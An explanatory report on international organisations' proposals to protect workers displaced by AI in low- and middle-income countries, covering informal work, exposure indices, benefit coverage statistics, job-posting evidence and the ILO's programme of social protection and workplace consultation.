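# How international organisations propose to protect workers displaced by AI in low- and middle-income countries, and what has been put into practice

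## Displacement, informal work and the powers of international organisations

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of the work of many clerks, call-centre agents and other office staff, and international organisations expect some of them to lose their jobs. In rich countries, a dismissed employee can often claim unemployment benefit and find a place on a training course. Most workers in low- and middle-income countries (the World Bank's name for all countries below its high-income line) can do neither. Four bodies have proposed ways to protect them: the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work; the World Bank, which finances development; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble; and the wider United Nations. Most of the schemes that could carry out their proposals have nothing to do with AI. Governments built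 them for ordinary unemployment, old age, drought or the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Exposure and displacement

Displacement is the loss of a job because technology does the work. The term also covers hiring that doesn't happen for the same reason, which is harder to detect. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, gives the example of a customer-service centre that hires fewer entry-level agents because chatbots handle basic queries. The young people it would have hired appear in no company record, and a benefit for dismissed workers would not reach them because they never held the job.

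AI exposure measures the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or assist with. News reports often confuse it with displacement, but it does not show whether any employer has bought the software, or whether the software costs less than the wage, which may be very low in a poor country. In *Strengthening Institutions for Decent Work Amid Global Uncertainty and Persistent Challenges*, ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo (2025) told the IMF's ministerial committee that exposure does not imply that jobs will disappear. Exposure indicates which occupations' tasks might change soonest, and the ILO estimates that nearly one worker in four is in such an occupation.

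Economists distinguish automation, in which AI takes over a worker's task, from augmentation, in which it helps the worker do the task. Software that reads and files loan applications automates part of a bank clerk's job, while software that drafts a letter for the clerk to correct augments it. The distinction is harder to draw for a whole workplace than for a single task. If AI lets ten agents answer the calls that once needed fifteen, it has augmented ten jobs, and the employer may cut the other five. Whether that happens depends on demand for the service and on managers' decisions. Houngbo particularly stresses negotiation between employers and workers over how a firm introduces the technology.

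### Why job loss may not show up as unemployment

Informal work is work outside labour law and social insurance, either because the law does not cover it or because nobody applies the law. Illegal trades are not included. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the ILO's statistics, notes that informality is a characteristic of the job, not the worker, so the same person can move between formal and informal jobs. Street vendors and most small farmers are typical cases, but WIEGO, a research network on informal workers, points out that formal businesses also have informal jobs. For instance, a registered company may employ people without enrolling them in social insurance.

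Most workers in poorer countries are informally employed. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8 per cent of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2024, and nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries. ILO figures from January 2026, reported by Macao News, put the share at 90.2 per cent in low-income countries and 83.4 per cent in lower-middle-income ones. According to Houngbo, informal employment has grown by 13.7 per cent since 2014, faster than formal employment, which has grown by 12.6 per cent.

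Suppose a company in a lower-middle-income country dismisses a data-entry clerk. She may receive a severance payment if the employer honours it, but she has no unemployment benefit and her savings last only a few weeks. She can't afford to wait for another office job, so she starts selling cooked food or riding a motorcycle taxi. Under the standard definition that Our World in Data sets out, anyone of working age who worked for at least an hour in the reference period, typically a week, is employed. The next labour force survey therefore counts her as employed, and the unemployment rate doesn't rise, even though she has lost income and social insurance.

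The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* acknowledges that the unemployment rate, the ILO's own headline statistic, is a poor guide to the labour market in countries where workers "cannot afford to be unemployed". One alternative is the jobs gap, which counts everyone without a job who wants one, including people who have stopped looking. It came to 435 million people in 2023, more than double the number of unemployed. But the jobs gap would also miss the former clerk, because she has work. She would show up only in figures on informality, earnings or underemployment (working fewer hours than one wants).

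This is why a steady global unemployment rate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Conor Lennon (2026), writing for the UN's news service, reported an ILO projection that unemployment would be about 4.9 per cent in 2026, or 186 million people, and a warning that progress on the quality of work had stalled. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) likewise found no sign of a jobless future, but it did find persistent deficits in social protection, working conditions and workers' ability to organise.

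It is much less certain how many displaced workers take this route, because the statistics above are snapshots of whole labour markets and do not follow individuals from a dismissal into their next job. The best support for the idea that lack of money drives people into informal work is research, cited by the ILO, in which unemployment benefits let people postpone taking an informal or precarious job. Displacement could plausibly also reduce the incomes of people whose own work AI cannot do at all, since if many former office workers start selling food on the same streets, more sellers will share the same customers.

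### Insurance, assistance and help to find work

Governments have three main ways to support someone in the clerk's position, and the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* (2025) calls them the pillars of social protection.

Workers earn social insurance benefits through contributions, usually a percentage of the wage that the employer deducts and tops up. Thailand's unemployment insurance is an example. According to the ILO, the government extended how long people could draw benefits and reduced contributions after the 2011 floods. A scheme for ordinary job loss can therefore also help people through an unusual shock, but only if they already belong to it, and most informal workers do not.

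Social assistance requires no contributions. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) defines it as tax-financed benefits for individuals or households in need. One example is South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment that the government created during the COVID-19 pandemic for working-age adults with little or no income. Such a grant can reach someone who has never had a formal job. However, it is usually small, and eligibility depends on poverty, so a dismissed clerk whose husband still earns may not qualify. The ILO uses the term "missing middle" for people who are neither poor enough for assistance nor registered for insurance.

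Active labour market programmes help people into work through training, job matching or wage subsidies. China, for instance, pays firms a one-time subsidy for hiring university graduates and registered unemployed people, but only if the firm enrols them in social insurance. This condition steers recruits into formal jobs. Neither this subsidy nor the Thai and South African schemes were designed to address AI.

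Many countries rely on a simpler measure, severance pay that the law requires employers to provide. The ILO found unemployment benefit schemes in 93 of 194 countries and territories. Of the 101 without one, 80 require separation payments. The ILO considers this limited protection. In most of these countries the firm must fund the payment, often when it is short of money, and a single payment can run out before the worker finds another job.

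### How much protection exists

The World Bank's main annual study, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), reports that three in four people in low-income countries would receive no benefit of any kind if they lost their job. Across all low- and middle-income countries, 1.6 billion workers are not covered by any scheme, and another 400 million have benefits too small to lift them out of poverty or soften the shock of losing a job.

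The World Development Report takes the three-in-four figure from the World Bank's social protection report of the year before, where it has a wider meaning. There, it is the share of people in low-income countries who have no social protection coverage of any kind. The remaining quarter might receive a food transfer or live with a pensioner, so they would not necessarily get anything if they were dismissed.

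The ILO uses a narrower measure, the share of unemployed people who receive a cash unemployment benefit, and finds far lower coverage. In low-income countries the share was 0.2 per cent in 2023. The world figure was 16.7 per cent, up from 15.4 per cent in 2015, and the United Nations still gave it as the latest in its 2026 report.

| Country income group | Unemployed people receiving benefits, 2015 (ILO) | Unemployed people receiving benefits, 2023 (ILO) | Social protection spending, share of GDP (World Bank) | Social protection spending without health, share of GDP (ILO) |
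|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Lower-middle | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Upper-middle | 15.1% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| High | 44.0% | 56.1% | not given | 16.2% |

Even these figures may overstate current benefit coverage because, as the ILO notes, the 2023 data still reflect the large emergency payments that the United States and other countries made in 2020 and 2021. The ILO also counts only people whom surveys classify as unemployed, so it leaves out the former clerk who now sells food and has no benefit either.

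A legal right to unemployment benefits does not ensure that workers receive them. In lower-middle-income countries, about one worker in four has a legal right to some unemployment benefit, but only one unemployed person in forty receives it. The first figure is a share of the whole labour force and the second a share of the unemployed, but this difference cannot explain such a large gap. The ILO attributes the gap to strict qualifying conditions, the exclusion of certain contracts and sectors, and informality. In low-income countries, the ILO estimates that the share of workers with a legal right to unemployment benefits is zero.

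The World Bank and the ILO give different figures for spending on social protection. The World Bank puts it at 1.6 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in low-income countries, 3.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 6.4 per cent in upper-middle-income countries. The ILO's figure is half as large for the low-income group and higher for the other two. The two organisations compile their data separately and the ILO leaves out health care, so combining the two series in one calculation would be a mistake. In both series, the share of GDP spent rises steeply with national income, so the countries with the most informal work, which are also the poorest, spend the smallest share. Very little of the money anywhere goes to labour market programmes, which help people into jobs. By the World Bank's averages, these programmes take 0.25 per cent of GDP worldwide and reach about 5 per cent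 of the population.

### What each organisation can do

International organisations influence governments in quite different ways, but none can itself enrol the clerk in an insurance scheme or order her government to pay her.

Delegates of governments, employers and workers adopt the ILO's treaties, called conventions, by a two-thirds majority at the annual International Labour Conference. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must bring their law and practice into line with it and report regularly to the ILO, whose experts publish criticism but cannot impose fines. The Conference also adopts recommendations, which are non-binding guidance. Two conventions already deal with unemployment benefit. Convention No. 102, from 1952, sets minimum standards for social security, and Convention No. 168, from 1988, sets higher ones. The ILO explains that No. 168 addresses unemployment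 with economic, technological or structural causes, so it fits job loss through AI, but few states have ratified it.

The World Bank lends money and gives advice. It offers middle-income governments loans on better terms than most could get from private lenders, and it offers the poorest governments grants or very cheap loans. A government that wants to build a register of informal workers or a cash transfer system can ask the Bank to finance it, and the two then agree on how the money will be used. Some loans require the government to pass particular reforms first. A World Development Report offers research and advice that governments are free to ignore, and its proposals matter in practice when a finance ministry decides to fund them through borrowing or from its own budget.

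The IMF reviews the economy of almost every member country, normally once a year, and publishes advice that the government is free to ignore. When a country borrows from it, however, the IMF pays out the loan in instalments and attaches conditions, typically on the budget deficit, taxes and public debt, and sometimes a minimum level of social spending. This gives it considerable influence over whether a government can fund new benefits. The ILO, which has no comparable money to lend, tries to influence these decisions from outside. Houngbo told the same IMF committee that the ILO was working with the Fund on how debt and budget analysis should account for social protection.

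Declarations by the UN General Assembly or the G20 group of large economies are not legally binding, and no court or inspector checks whether governments follow them. Campaigners and officials can still cite them when pressing governments that signed them, and some lead to programmes with staff and budgets. UN treaties, however, bind the states that are party to them. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, for example, recognises a right to social security, although it allows parties to realise the right gradually and within their means.

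### Chronology, 2019–2026

- June 2019: The International Labour Conference adopts the ILO Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work, a statement of aims for a period of rapid technological change. It is not a convention, and states cannot ratify it.
- June 2021: The Conference sets the objective of adequate protection for workers in all types of employment. Many governments' pandemic measures, the ILO observed that year, had been temporary and ill-suited to informal workers.
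- September 2021: The UN Secretary-General launches the Global Accelerator on Jobs and Social Protection for Just Transitions, which is meant to help governments plan and finance both.
- January 2024: IMF staff publish *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which finds, in GIGA's summary, that about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are vulnerable to AI.
- May 2025: The ILO publishes the study of generative AI and jobs behind its estimate that nearly one worker in four is in an exposed occupation.
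- 2026: The World Bank devotes its World Development Report to AI, and the International Labour Conference adopts a convention on platform work, meaning paid work that a digital platform assigns or arranges.

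## Estimates of jobs at risk and the losses observed so far

The ILO estimates that nearly one worker in four is in an exposed occupation, based on an index it built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg et al., 2025) explains the method. The index covers only generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, speech or computer code. ILO and World Bank researchers have since applied its scores to 135 countries, so any flaw in the scores carries over into their estimates for poorer countries.

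### How the ILO–NASK index scores an occupation

Gmyrek and colleagues treat an occupation as a set of tasks and score the tasks first. They used a detailed list kept by Poland's labour ministry, with 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations. The Polish occupations fit into the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which the ILO uses for its global statistics.

1. The researchers drew a sample of 2,861 tasks and recruited 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, from 0 (AI cannot automate the task) to 100 (AI can automate it fully).
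2. Labour market specialists from the ILO, NASK and the ministry reviewed 608 of these tasks and entered their own score where they disagreed. On a scale of 0 to 1, they cut a welding task from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised the task of estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.
3. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, received both scores for each of the 608 tasks and proposed an adjusted one, which the researchers averaged. The models then adjusted the remaining 2,253 tasks by comparison with similar tasks.
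4. The adjusted scores served as examples for a language model, which scored the 3,265 tasks in the international classification. The researchers checked 364 scores that had moved by more than a quarter since the index's 2023 version, and settled the 64 hardest cases in discussion.
5. With those decisions added to its examples, the language model scored all 29,753 Polish tasks.

People therefore rated fewer than one in ten of the Polish tasks, and AI supplied the other scores. Half of the survey respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own job. The specialists' review was meant to correct for this. The two language models' adjusted scores correlate at 0.96, but this shows only that the method is stable, since both models could make the same mistake. *AI's Economic Impact*, the World Development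 Report's chapter on jobs and productivity, provides more reassuring evidence, as it compares the index with other measures of exposure and finds correlations of between 0.65 and 0.91.

The mean and standard deviation of an occupation's task scores then determine its category. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

| Category | Mean | Further condition | Example (mean, spread) |
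|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | 0.6 or more | Mean minus spread is at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to under 0.6 | None in practice | Contact centre information clerks (0.58, 0.06) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to under 0.5 | Mean plus spread is at least 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers (0.49, 0.09) |
| Gradient 1 | Under 0.4 | Mean plus spread is at least 0.5 | Cashiers and ticket clerks (0.39, 0.14) |
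| Minimal exposure | Under 0.5 | Mean plus spread is above 0.4 but below 0.5 | Motorcycle drivers (0.25, 0.17) |
| Not exposed | Any other case | | Primary school teachers (0.26, 0.09) |

An invented occupation, "permit clerk", illustrates the rule. It has four tasks: entering applications (0.70), checking forms for gaps (0.65), sending standard replies (0.65) and updating a register (0.60). The mean score is 0.65 and the spread is about 0.04. Subtracting the spread from the mean leaves 0.61, which is above 0.5, so the permit clerk belongs in gradient 4. AI could do a large part of every task, and little of the job would remain for a person.

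Another invented worker, a "clinic helper", types appointment letters (0.75), updates patient records (0.55), takes temperatures (0.05) and walks patients to the wards (0.05). Her mean score is only 0.35, but adding the spread of about 0.31 gives 0.66, which puts her in gradient 1. AI could take over much of her typing, but the clinic would still need someone to look after the patients. For this reason the researchers associate the lower gradients with augmentation and the highest with automation.

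The index gives every task the same weight, because neither classification records how long a task takes. If the clinic helper spent four-fifths of her day typing letters, her score would be the same, though her job would be much less secure. The thresholds can also rate an occupation with a lower mean score as more exposed. Taxi and van drivers, with a mean of 0.28 and a wide spread, count as exposed, while telecommunications engineering technicians, with a mean of 0.45, count as minimally exposed because their scores cluster just below the threshold.

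Worldwide, 3.3 per cent of workers are in gradient 4. The share is 4.7 per cent among women and 2.4 per cent among men, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on how many jobs generative AI could affect if every employer adopted it fully.

### Exposure in richer and poorer countries

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, combined the scores with employment data from 135 countries. About 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries fall into one of the four gradients, compared with about 15 per cent in low-income countries. The ILO's own global model, which fills data gaps differently, gives 34 and 11 per cent.

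The 135 countries account for 67 per cent of the world's employment but only 31 per cent of employment in upper-middle-income countries, largely because China is missing. Some countries publish employment data only for broad occupational groups. For those, the researchers used detailed exposure scores from a similar country, chosen by income, population, region, internet use and mix of occupations.

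Most of the gap between rich and poor countries is in gradients 3 and 4. These contain about 17 per cent of women's jobs and 11 per cent of men's in high-income countries, but under 3 per cent of jobs for either sex in low-income countries, where few people work in offices. The shares in gradients 1 and 2 differ less between rich and poor countries. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which announces its World Development Report, shows the same pattern.

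| Estimate | High-income countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in any exposure gradient (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler) | about 32% | about 15% (low-income only) |
| Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI (World Bank) | 14.2% | 4.5% (all low- and middle-income) |
| Jobs that AI could make considerably more productive (World Bank) | 18.7% | 16.2% (all low- and middle-income) |

These jobs are only 4.5 per cent of the total, but they are among the better ones in poorer countries. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed occupations, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which AI might do much of the office work before poorer countries have created the jobs. Office work gave many women and young people in today's rich countries their first secure job.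 The bypass is a forecast, so surveys of existing jobs cannot confirm it.

The lower gradients also may not mean that AI will help workers. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to assess directly whether technology, including robots and conventional software as well as AI, would replace or assist workers in 18,797 tasks across 124 economies. In every country, tasks in which technology would only replace labour outnumbered those in which it would only assist, although in about half of exposed tasks it could do either. Where AI was central to the automation in low- and middle-income countries, it would mostly replace labour. The World Bank's 16.2 per cent is therefore better read as a potential gain than as a count of safe jobs.

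### Internet access and the timing of gains and losses

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler divided jobs exposed to AI according to whether the people in them have internet access, because a shop assistant, for example, cannot use AI to manage stock without it. They had suitable data for 49 countries, excluding China, with 43 per cent of global employment. For 18 countries whose surveys had no usable question about access, they predicted it from each worker's age, education and occupation and from national figures such as electricity supply. In countries where they could check, the prediction was right for 83 per cent of people.

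In these 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs are in gradients 1 and 2, and people without internet access hold 66.9 million of them. The gap in access is widest in the poorest countries. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so about 1.2 per cent of Malian workers could use AI in an exposed job.

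Workers in the automation gradients, whose jobs AI could replace, are much more likely to have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of university graduates are in these gradients, and 72 per cent of those graduates are already online. The researchers conclude that poorer countries may see losses from AI before gains, because poor internet access holds back the workers AI could help and does little to protect those it could replace.

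This asymmetry concerns what is technically possible. Many of the surveys recorded whether a household has internet access, which is a rough guide to whether an employer could install AI. Few employers in poorer countries use AI extensively. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, an analysis of usage data, estimates that AI adoption in middle-income countries is about a quarter of the high-income level and has barely begun in low-income ones. In World Bank surveys of formal firms, the share using AI in more advanced ways, such as AI agents or automated workflows, averaged 10 per cent across six developing countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, compared with 24 per cent in the United States.

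### Correcting for what workers actually do

The 15 per cent figure is based on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. But a secretary in a low-income country may spend more of the day carrying paper files and less drafting reports. To test the assumption, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used skills surveys from 46 countries in which workers described their tasks. They measured computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work and non-routine work with people. They then estimated how these measures relate to exposure across all 46 countries, and used the result to predict each country's exposure from the tasks its workers reported.

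Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Even in highly exposed occupations, workers in poorer countries did less analytical and more manual work. The correction is approximate. Many of the surveys for poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only towns and cities. Their questions also differed from those in the richer countries' surveys, so the researchers had to infer most task measures from answers about computer use. They corrected only average scores and did not re-sort occupations into gradients, so the 15 per cent figure has no corrected version.

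Other researchers reach the same conclusion with different methods. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025), which covers 108 countries and uses another index, finds workers in low-income countries about 0.8 standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, with the standard deviation measured among American workers. Most of the difference arises because people in the same occupation do different work in different countries. Garg and colleagues compared each task under local conditions with the same task under American ones. In low-income economies, 43.2 per cent of the comparisons involved a task that technology could feasibly take over in the United States but not locally, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies.

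The 15 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, but Garg and colleagues found clerical occupations, which include data entry, exposed even in low-income countries. AI can assist most with analytical tasks, which workers in poorer countries perform less often, so the correction reduces the likely gains as well as the likely losses.

### The World Bank's 43 million workers

The World Development Report states that workers and firms that are highly exposed to AI but poorly equipped to use it account for about 10 per cent of employment in low- and middle-income countries, "comprising about 43 million workers". These workers are concentrated in business and professional services, retail, and customer and legal services.

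The figures of 43 million and 10 per cent are inconsistent if "employment" means all employment. If 43 million is 10 per cent, total employment is 430 million, but according to the same passage, 2 billion workers in these countries have inadequate social protection or none. Of those 2 billion, 43 million is about 2 per cent.

The 43 million would be 10 per cent of 430 million, but the sentence does not mention a group of that size and refers readers to the chapter on jobs and productivity. The percentage may describe a narrower group, such as workers in countries with suitable data, or the 43 million may be only the part of the 10 per cent who work in the listed sectors. The two readings differ more than fourfold, so a government budgeting for support would need to know which is correct. The World Bank's own estimate that 4.5 per cent of jobs are at risk of automation would come to at least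 90 million jobs.

### Why exposure scores date quickly

Gmyrek and colleagues call their results a static snapshot of the start of 2025, and they produced the scores with the help of language models that were on the market in 2024. In 2023 they had scored some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes, as high as 0.9. They lowered these scores after two years of experience showed that people still had to do much of the work. They also raised the scores of web developers and financial specialists, because AI could now handle images and sound and carry out tasks with several steps. The average across all occupations barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29.

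AI has improved much faster since then. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

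The 41 per cent figure is for freelance projects, which are self-contained and digital. Most jobs also involve colleagues, customers or physical work, so the figure does not mean that AI could do 41 per cent of jobs. The rise still matters because these projects are complete pieces of work, and the 2025 index is based on the assumption that many professional tasks still need a person to finish them. A graphic designer's mean score of 0.49, for instance, is based on a judgement about tools that are now far behind the best available. Scores for manual tasks are probably less out of date. A government that used the 2025 gradients to decide who qualifies for support could therefore miss professionals whose exposure has risen since.

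### What job advertisements show

Researchers who look for actual losses mostly count online job advertisements, because these appear sooner than official statistics and record the employer, occupation and required skills. They usually compare occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a World Bank study of 285 million postings in the United States, Liu, Wang and Yu compared occupations in which AI could easily replace workers with similarly exposed occupations in which workers were harder to replace. If, hypothetically, postings fell by 12 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, they would attribute the extra 7 percentage points to AI, which is reasonable only if postings in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

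The widest study of this kind covers 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. According to the World Development Report, job postings for roles that AI could easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. In low- and middle-income countries, the estimated effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The World Bank attributes the difference to slower adoption and warns that the data do not fully represent poorer countries. An average across so many countries may also hide losses in a few occupations or cities.

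In South Asia, a World Bank analysis of 196,202 firms links generative AI to a 1.6 per cent fall in job postings. The World Development Report's text presents this as the overall decline after ChatGPT's release, but the note under its chart defines it as the change associated with a rise in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The figure therefore compares hiring at higher and lower levels of exposure, and total postings may have risen or fallen. Monthly listings fell by about 20 per cent among the most exposed white-collar occupations in which AI can readily replace workers. The slowdown was greater at multinational companies' South Asian affiliates than at local firms with no foreign customers. Outsourcing firms and online freelancers have also lost work.

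In China, a study of online job postings from 2018 to 2024 found that displacement fell hardest on positions that were entry-level, well paid or required a high level of education, particularly in the larger and richer cities. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an earlier study that used new postings on a large Chinese platform between September 2021 and August 2023. It looked for a sudden jump at the date of ChatGPT's release, a design called regression discontinuity. That date is a weak marker for China because ChatGPT has a low market share there and the government lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions only days later, in December 2022. The longer study is better evidence because it does not depend on a short period around one date.

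British data show how easily such comparisons can mislead. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that by mid-2025 live job adverts had fallen by 10 per cent for every 30 percentile points of AI exposure, relative to less exposed occupations. But the gap between more and less exposed occupations was already changing before ChatGPT, and the exposed occupations are mostly those that people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82). Changes in remote working after the pandemic could therefore account for some or all of the fall. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports slower growth in postings at American firms with more exposure to AI agents. It is less open to this objection because it finds no significant relationship before the release date that divides its sample. However, American firms use AI far more than firms in most of the countries discussed here.

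Even a perfect comparison of job adverts would be an incomplete measure of job losses. An advert may not lead to a hire, and a firm can stop advertising without dismissing anyone, or dismiss people without having advertised. Adverts also do not show what work people find after leaving a job, and they exclude street vendors, domestic workers and most small farmers. In a country where nine in ten workers are informal, online postings cover a small and unusual part of the labour market, although AI is most likely to replace people in that part.

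Employment figures cover more workers, but those available are too old to show much about the effects of generative AI. The World Development Report finds that in low- and middle-income countries, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment between 2012 and 2023, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell. Nearly all of this growth came before ChatGPT, which was released at the end of 2022. It probably reflects the long-running movement of workers from farming into services, so it is not good evidence that AI creates jobs or leaves them unharmed.

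### Cheaper AI and informal work

No data set yet follows displaced workers into informal jobs, so economists have tried to model the process. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers are informal. Formal firms produce goods with machinery, formal workers and imported AI. Informal workers produce local goods and services with their labour alone, and each additional worker adds less output than the one before. People can move freely between the two sectors. The country borrows abroad at an interest rate that depends on its debt.

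The researchers then lower the world price of AI by 1 per cent. The effect depends mainly on how readily firms swap AI for formal labour when relative prices change (the elasticity of substitution). If the two are close substitutes, firms buy more AI and need fewer formal workers, and people who would otherwise have had formal jobs move into informal work. If they are complements, cheaper AI makes formal workers more useful, so formal employment, output, wages and investment all rise.

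The model also gives a way to calculate how far displaced workers could crowd informal trades. In it, the price of informal goods relative to formal ones is

p = [((1 − ω) / ω) × (C_f / C_i)]^(1/η)

where C_f and C_i are the amounts of formal and informal goods that households consume, ω is the weight of formal goods in their spending, and η measures how willingly they switch between the two. Suppose that displaced workers raise informal output by 10 per cent while the consumption of formal goods stays the same. If η is 1, the price of informal goods falls by about 9 per cent and the sector's total takings do not change, so more sellers share the same money. If η is 0.5, the price falls by about 17 per cent and total takings shrink. In the full model, rising incomes elsewhere in the economy can offset some of this loss.

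Montes-Rojas and colleagues assume the degree of substitution in their model, so they do not establish which case applies in practice. Garg and colleagues find that AI mostly replaces labour in poorer countries, which suggests the harmful case, but their finding rests on a language model's assessment of tasks and not on observed hiring. The Montes-Rojas model also simplifies the move into informal work. It assumes that people can change sectors freely, which makes wages equal in the two sectors, and it uses a single representative household for everyone. It therefore cannot measure the pay and social insurance that a clerk loses when a formal job ends.

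## The International Labour Organization's programme of labour standards and negotiated change

The ILO argues that protections it has promoted for decades, such as notice before dismissal, unemployment benefit and collective bargaining, would help workers who lose their jobs to AI if more governments put them into practice. It has not proposed a special benefit for these workers. *A moment of choice* (2026), Director-General Gilbert Houngbo's report to that year's International Labour Conference, makes this case most fully. The report has no legal force, and much of its last chapter is questions for governments, employers and workers.

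### Why the ILO starts with institutions

Houngbo draws on history to argue that AI's effects on workers are not fixed in advance. Early industrialisation displaced workers, lengthened the working day and held wages down. Information technology later brought new forms of outsourcing, often with weaker protection. In both cases, he writes, productivity gains led to wider social progress only over time, with the help of labour institutions, social protection, trade unions and collective bargaining.

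If AI makes it cheaper for a bank to process loans, someone has to decide how to divide the savings among owners, customers and staff. Clerks with no union and little legal protection will have hardly any say, which is why Houngbo thinks AI could widen inequality where institutions are weak.

The historical argument is incomplete because the countries that built strong labour institutions were also growing rich, so wages would probably have risen somewhat without those institutions. Houngbo also expects AI to transform more jobs than it eliminates, but this forecast relies on the 2025 exposure index, which is already dated. Income support may therefore matter more than he assumes in his report.

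The report builds on the Centenary Declaration, in which the ILO (2019) undertook to harness technological progress "including through social dialogue", its term for negotiation, consultation and exchange of information between governments, employers and workers. The Declaration also called for investment in people's capabilities, stronger institutions of work and policies for growth and employment, and Houngbo organises his answer to AI around the same aims. In *ILO 100 Declaration*, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) welcomed the Declaration as a promise of basic protection for all workers, including those in the informal economy. Delegates adopted the Centenary Declaration more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the ILO is adapting an existing programme to generative AI.

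Houngbo sees room for that programme because most rules on AI contain little about work. Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026) reports that fewer than one in five AI ethics guidelines mention international labour standards. Houngbo thinks existing standards, such as those on discrimination and workplace safety, already apply to AI, but he leaves open whether software that monitors or manages workers needs new ones.

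### Income support between jobs

Houngbo wants social protection systems to prepare for more people moving between jobs and more young people struggling to find a first one. He calls it essential to attach benefits to the individual instead of to an employer or contract. For example, under a portable scheme, a clerk who paid into a pension for six years and then became a motorcycle taxi driver would keep those years on record and could add to them from her new earnings.

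Portability alone doesn't put any money into a self-employed driver's account while she is driving. Employers normally pay part of an employee's contribution, but she has no employer. The ILO report suggests adapting contribution and eligibility rules to broken work histories. It also notes that mobile payment systems have helped self-employed people join health schemes voluntarily and pay into pensions more flexibly. Neither example involves unemployment benefit, which is harder to offer to the self-employed because an administrator can't easily tell whether a driver has lost her work or had a slow month.

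Another measure is to link income support with job matching, career guidance and training, so that people who claim benefits also get help finding work. Public employment services already use AI to match people with vacancies, and Houngbo wants human counsellors to stay in charge of this work. He warns that training unconnected to employers' needs can raise expectations without leading to jobs.

He is cautious about benefits that require no contributions. He predicts that demand for them may rise as more people fail to qualify for social insurance, but he doesn't propose a particular grant, and the report contains no benefit level, target date or estimate of cost. According to an Irish union delegate's account, *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* (Joyce, 2026), the same Conference's conclusions on gender equality are more specific, calling for social protection coverage to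 grow by two percentage points a year.

These measures could become harder to fund just as more people need them. If AI reduces formal employment, fewer people pay social insurance contributions, and governments may also collect less income tax. Better administration can also raise costs, because people who didn't know they qualified start to claim. ILO standards call for collective financing, in which contributions or taxes from many people and firms pay for the benefits of the few who need them at any one time.

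Houngbo mentions three possible sources of revenue: levies on digital platforms, taxes on digital profits and "robot taxes" on machines or software that replace workers. He writes that governments and experts are increasingly discussing them, but he does not endorse any. He is more supportive of fair and effective taxation in general, and of the negotiations on a UN convention on international tax cooperation.

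### Consultation before employers introduce AI

The ILO's most characteristic measure is workplace consultation. Houngbo wants employers and workers to discuss how their firm designs and uses AI systems, and suggests that some firms may need new bodies for this, such as joint AI committees.

If a bank planned to buy software that answers customers' questions, for instance, its union could ask which tasks the software would take over and what data it would collect about staff. The two sides might agree to retrain some customer-service agents and let others leave through normal turnover. The agents could point out which enquiries the software would handle badly. Houngbo thinks employers benefit from this kind of advice, and notes that many buy ready-made systems they don't fully understand.

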